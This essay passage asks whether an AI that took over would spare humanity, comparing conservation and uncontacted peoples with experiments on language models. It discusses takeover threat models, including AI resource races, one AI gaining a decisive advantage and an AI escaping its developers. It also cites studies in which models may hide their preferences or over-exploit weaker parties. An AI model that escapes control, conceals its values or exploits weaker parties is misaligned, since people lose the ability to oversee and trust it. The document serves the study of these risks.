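### Slight caring and a slight share

One commenter on Greenblatt's notes argues that an AI that cared slightly about people wouldn't necessarily give them a small share of its resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the fruit budget on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe may be a galaxy, and an AI that cared only slightly about people could presumably find something it would rather do with it.

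A little algebra shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose an AI has resources *R* and spends *x* of them on people. If its satisfaction is

*ax* + *b*(*R* − *x*),

and *b* is even slightly larger than *a*, it does best to spend nothing on people. But suppose that each extra unit spent on a goal matters less than the one before, and that its satisfaction is

*w* log *x* + (1 − *w*) log(*R* − *x*).

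It then does best with *x* = *wR*. If *w* is a billionth, people get a billionth of everything, however rich the AI becomes.

Greenblatt replies that he isn't assuming diminishing returns. By slight caring he means being willing to give up about a billionth of one's resources, even after learning how much that billionth could achieve. He would call the commenter's example a slight preference. He considers slight caring natural because people show it. He thinks even fairly utilitarian people wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The commenter answers that this describes some common behaviour of humans, and of minds made up of many competing parts, but is a poor fit for AIs trained to maximise a reward.

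Greenblatt's definition avoids the fallacy, but it leaves open whether an AI would care in this way. Governments have formally committed to doing so with their target of protecting 30% of land and sea. In practice they have favoured land that few people want, so conservation still tends to lose when it competes with other uses. An AI with a fixed quota for weak agents might also fill it with the least effort, for instance with simulated people who are easier to please.

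### The Sentinelese, the screwworm and the nature lover

Some people argue that a superintelligence might treat humanity the way India treats the people of North Sentinel Island. They say that India is far stronger than the islanders, gains nothing from them and has lost citizens to their arrows, yet leaves them alone out of respect for their way of life. They see this restraint as an example of alignment.

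The comparison leaves out the decades of gift visits and the island's low value to outsiders. The word "alignment" also fits poorly, because an aligned AI pursues what its developers intend, whereas India merely stays away. AI companies want systems that do valuable work. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that escapes into the woods with a small solar panel and bothers nobody, and he says OpenAI would consider it a failure and build another.

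In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would have a humanlike desire to conserve nature. Even if it did, they argue, people preserve the parts of nature they like. Pandas have many defenders, but few people have heard of the giant earwig. Screwworm flies lay their eggs in living animals, and the larvae eat the animals' flesh. With good enough technology, many people would want at least to anaesthetise the animals or make the flies lay their eggs in plants. An AI might similarly keep humans but change them to remove loneliness or music.

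Conservation history mostly supports them. The United States has already gone further than using an anaesthetic. It spent decades wiping out the screwworm on its territory by releasing sterile males. Rangers had killed the last wolves in Yellowstone by 1926, partly to protect the elk, and the government brought wolves back in 1995 after its ideas about nature changed.

No-contact policies let people keep customs that the surrounding society may dislike, but governments adopted them largely because contact can spread fatal diseases. Better medicine would weaken that reason, and supporters of controlled contact already argue that governments should make contact where doctors can keep people alive. An AI could presumably change people without infecting them, so the risk of disease would not give it a reason to hold back.

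In *Humble Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposes designing an AI to take seriously the chance that it is wrong, try small steps before large ones, and seek other people's approval before it acts. He compares it to a professor who knows far more about Kant than any student but admits that a student may be right on some point. He also worries about agents who do whatever they think best. If one person can bring about an outcome alone, one dissenter in a hundred can do so against everyone else's judgment. Isolated peoples face the same problem, since a single logger can start an epidemic among them.

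Schwitzgebel also draws on Daoism, an ancient Chinese philosophy, to imagine an AI that values humans as a nature lover values wild animals and lets human lives take their own course. A commenter, Jared Harris, warned that such an AI could end up preserving natural beauty against the wishes of the creatures concerned, or secretly manipulating them. Schwitzgebel was inclined to agree. According to a later comment, this attitude would give an AI almost unlimited licence to experiment on people or "manage" them.

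Wildlife managers do cull, sterilise, fence in and relocate animals, often out of affection for the species. Schwitzgebel's demand that the AI seek approval is the better safeguard. Humanity is in a stronger position here than the Korubo or the Sentinelese, whose wishes governments have to guess because asking would require contact. An AI could ask people what they want, in any language. But his proposal describes how developers should build a superintelligence, so it provides little reassurance about one that turns out differently from what they intended.

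### Problems with reasoning from the human cases

The peoples who are isolated today are the ones whom stronger societies didn't reach or didn't destroy, so looking only at them can make restraint seem more common than it was. Suppose there were once 100 isolated peoples. Fifteen lived too far away for outsiders to reach. Outsiders overran 80 of the other 85 and deliberately spared five. An observer who visited the 20 remaining peoples would find that all of them had been left alone, even though outsiders spared only about 6% of the peoples they could have destroyed. The true proportion is unknown, but Ribeiro's count of 87 lost groups out of 230 suggests that restraint was far from universal.

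Christiano's argument partly avoids this problem because he needs to show only that humans have some kindness, and five spared peoples out of 85 would be enough. Estimating humanity's chances, however, requires knowing the proportion of peoples who were spared.

Christiano thinks that if humanity dies after an AI takeover, the most likely reason is conflict between AIs. Suppose two AIs of equal size each double their industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect the Earth, its rival ends up twice its size. If both paused, they would lose less than a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. Each might prefer to spare humanity but be afraid to pause first. Miners face a similar choice when they expect others to take the gold if they don't. Over time, AIs that took more resources would also outgrow those that held back, so a slight concern for humans could disappear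 from the AI population even if it was common at first.

The AIs could avoid this by making and enforcing an agreement, as the Antarctic Treaty states have done with mining, although those states have so far had little to gain from it. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. That AI would no longer have to compete with rivals, but there would also be no one left who might restrain it.

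Governments have mostly spared land that is hard to reach or hard to farm. No place on Earth would be remote to an AI that starts here, and at first it would have only this planet's resources. Yudkowsky's figure of one part in 2.2 billion, the share of the Sun's output that reaches the Earth, describes an AI that already controls all of that output, but its incentive to use the Earth would be greatest before then.

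It's unclear how much land an AI would need. A commenter on *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* guessed at most 1% of the planet's surface, and probably ten to ten thousand times less, and expected minerals and energy to run short instead. The response treats the question as unsettled. Even if an AI's factories took up little land, their waste heat could do severe damage. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, nearly all of which ends up as heat. If an AI's industry released 600 times as much, that would equal about a tenth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and the planet would warm by roughly six or seven degrees Celsius even if the industry emitted no greenhouse gases. An industry that started at humanity's current power use and doubled every year would reach that level in a little over nine years. Christiano considers this sort of damage from rapid industrialisation both more important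 and more plausible than a Dyson sphere. An AI could cause it without wanting anything from humans, just as the crews who explored for gas at Camisea wanted nothing from the Nahua.

*What AIs learn from people.* Today's leading AIs begin as language models, which learn by predicting human writing. That writing includes Rondon's motto about dying rather than killing and many admiring accounts of conquest, so a model can continue a text in either spirit. Developers then train it further to be helpful and harmless. Christiano sees this as reason for hope, because the models imitate people who are known to be kind and are rewarded for seeming kind. Those rewards may also teach them to seem kind without being kind. Researchers have begun to measure how these models treat animals and weaker parties.

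### Experiments with language models

*Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on moral dilemmas that other researchers had put to people. When two boats were sinking and a model could save only one, it nearly always chose one human over several dogs or pigs, even 100 of them. Adults favoured humans less strongly than the models did, and children much less.

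In another dilemma, a human and a chimpanzee were both dying, and there was only enough medicine for one. Human participants favoured the human in every version. When the two had equal mental abilities, all seven models were indifferent. When the chimpanzee was more able, five models chose the chimpanzee and two stayed neutral. This suggests that the models may put humans first because they assume humans are more intelligent. If so, that preference would give humans little protection from a superintelligence. However, the question drew attention to mental ability, and Jotautaitė and colleagues caution that a model might give an irrelevant trait just as much weight if the question stressed that instead.

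The models also reproduced their makers' preferences among animals. In a separate test, researchers asked four models to continue sentences about killing, processing or eating various animals. The models refused 95% of the time for cats, dogs and dolphins, but mostly complied for pigs, cows and chickens. This looks much like the selective affection that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

*Utility Engineering* (2025) used GPT-4o's choices to estimate how many lives of one kind it would trade for another. The model valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. It also ranked the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. The model might deny such preferences if asked directly, so a friendly answer about humanity is weak evidence of how it would treat people. But the estimated preferences are also limited evidence, because they are only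 patterns in answers to hypothetical questions.

In *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models avoid harming animals while completing a task. Ten models acted as travel agents and booked outings for customers who never mentioned animals. One customer wanted an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, where the options included a bullfight and a flamenco show. Choosing at random would have avoided harming animals 65% of the time. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 64.7%, and the worst two scored 19%. When the instructions described the travel company as one that cares about people, animals and places, the scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points.

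The researchers designed the test so that the harmful option matched each request most closely, so an obedient agent would score badly even if it had nothing against animals. The test therefore shows how easily an agent doing a task can neglect a third party nobody has mentioned. The models did better where the public already objects. They avoided swimming with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but avoided a marine park in Orlando only 1% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they tended to score higher on activities whose cruelty gets more attention in searches, news and Wikipedia, although 13 is a small sample.

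Training can make a model more compassionate, at least for a while. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained a model on about 3,000 invented documents that associated good AI assistants with concern for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, against 40% for a model trained on questions and compassionate answers. It also became more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents had not covered. But after further training on 5,000 unrelated examples, its advantage was gone. This fits the argument that impressed Christiano, that continued training can reduce a model's kindness. However, the model was tiny by current standards, and the documents contained far more text than the questions and answers, so a frontier model might not forget as quickly.

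Unlike these tests, *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave a model power over weaker parties that shared its resources. In its game, four copies of the same model shared a pool of $120. In each of 12 rounds they could take money out, and whatever remained then doubled, up to $120. In one version, three "peasants" chose first, and a "king" could then take as much of the rest as it liked. If less than $12 remained, the pool was permanently lost.

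Under the rules, even a selfish king had good reason to hold back. Each $3 it took was worth $1 to it, but it would have received 75 cents from leaving that money in the pool. Taking it therefore gained the king only 25 cents that round and could destroy the pool for all later rounds. Many kings took too much anyway. Across 11 models, the share of games that lasted all 12 rounds was 72.7% lower with a king than among equals. With GPT-4o-mini as king, the pool collapsed after one round in every run. GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash sustained it for all 12 rounds in every run, and Borah found that GPT-4o behaved most like people in a similar game.

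Each model had five runs, with play money, and stronger models have appeared since. The successful kings' restraint is still instructive. In the runs that Borah plotted for GPT-4o and another model, o3, the king took very little in the early rounds, when money left in the pool would bring in more later. The king took a large part of what was left in the last round, when the peasants' share could no longer earn it anything.
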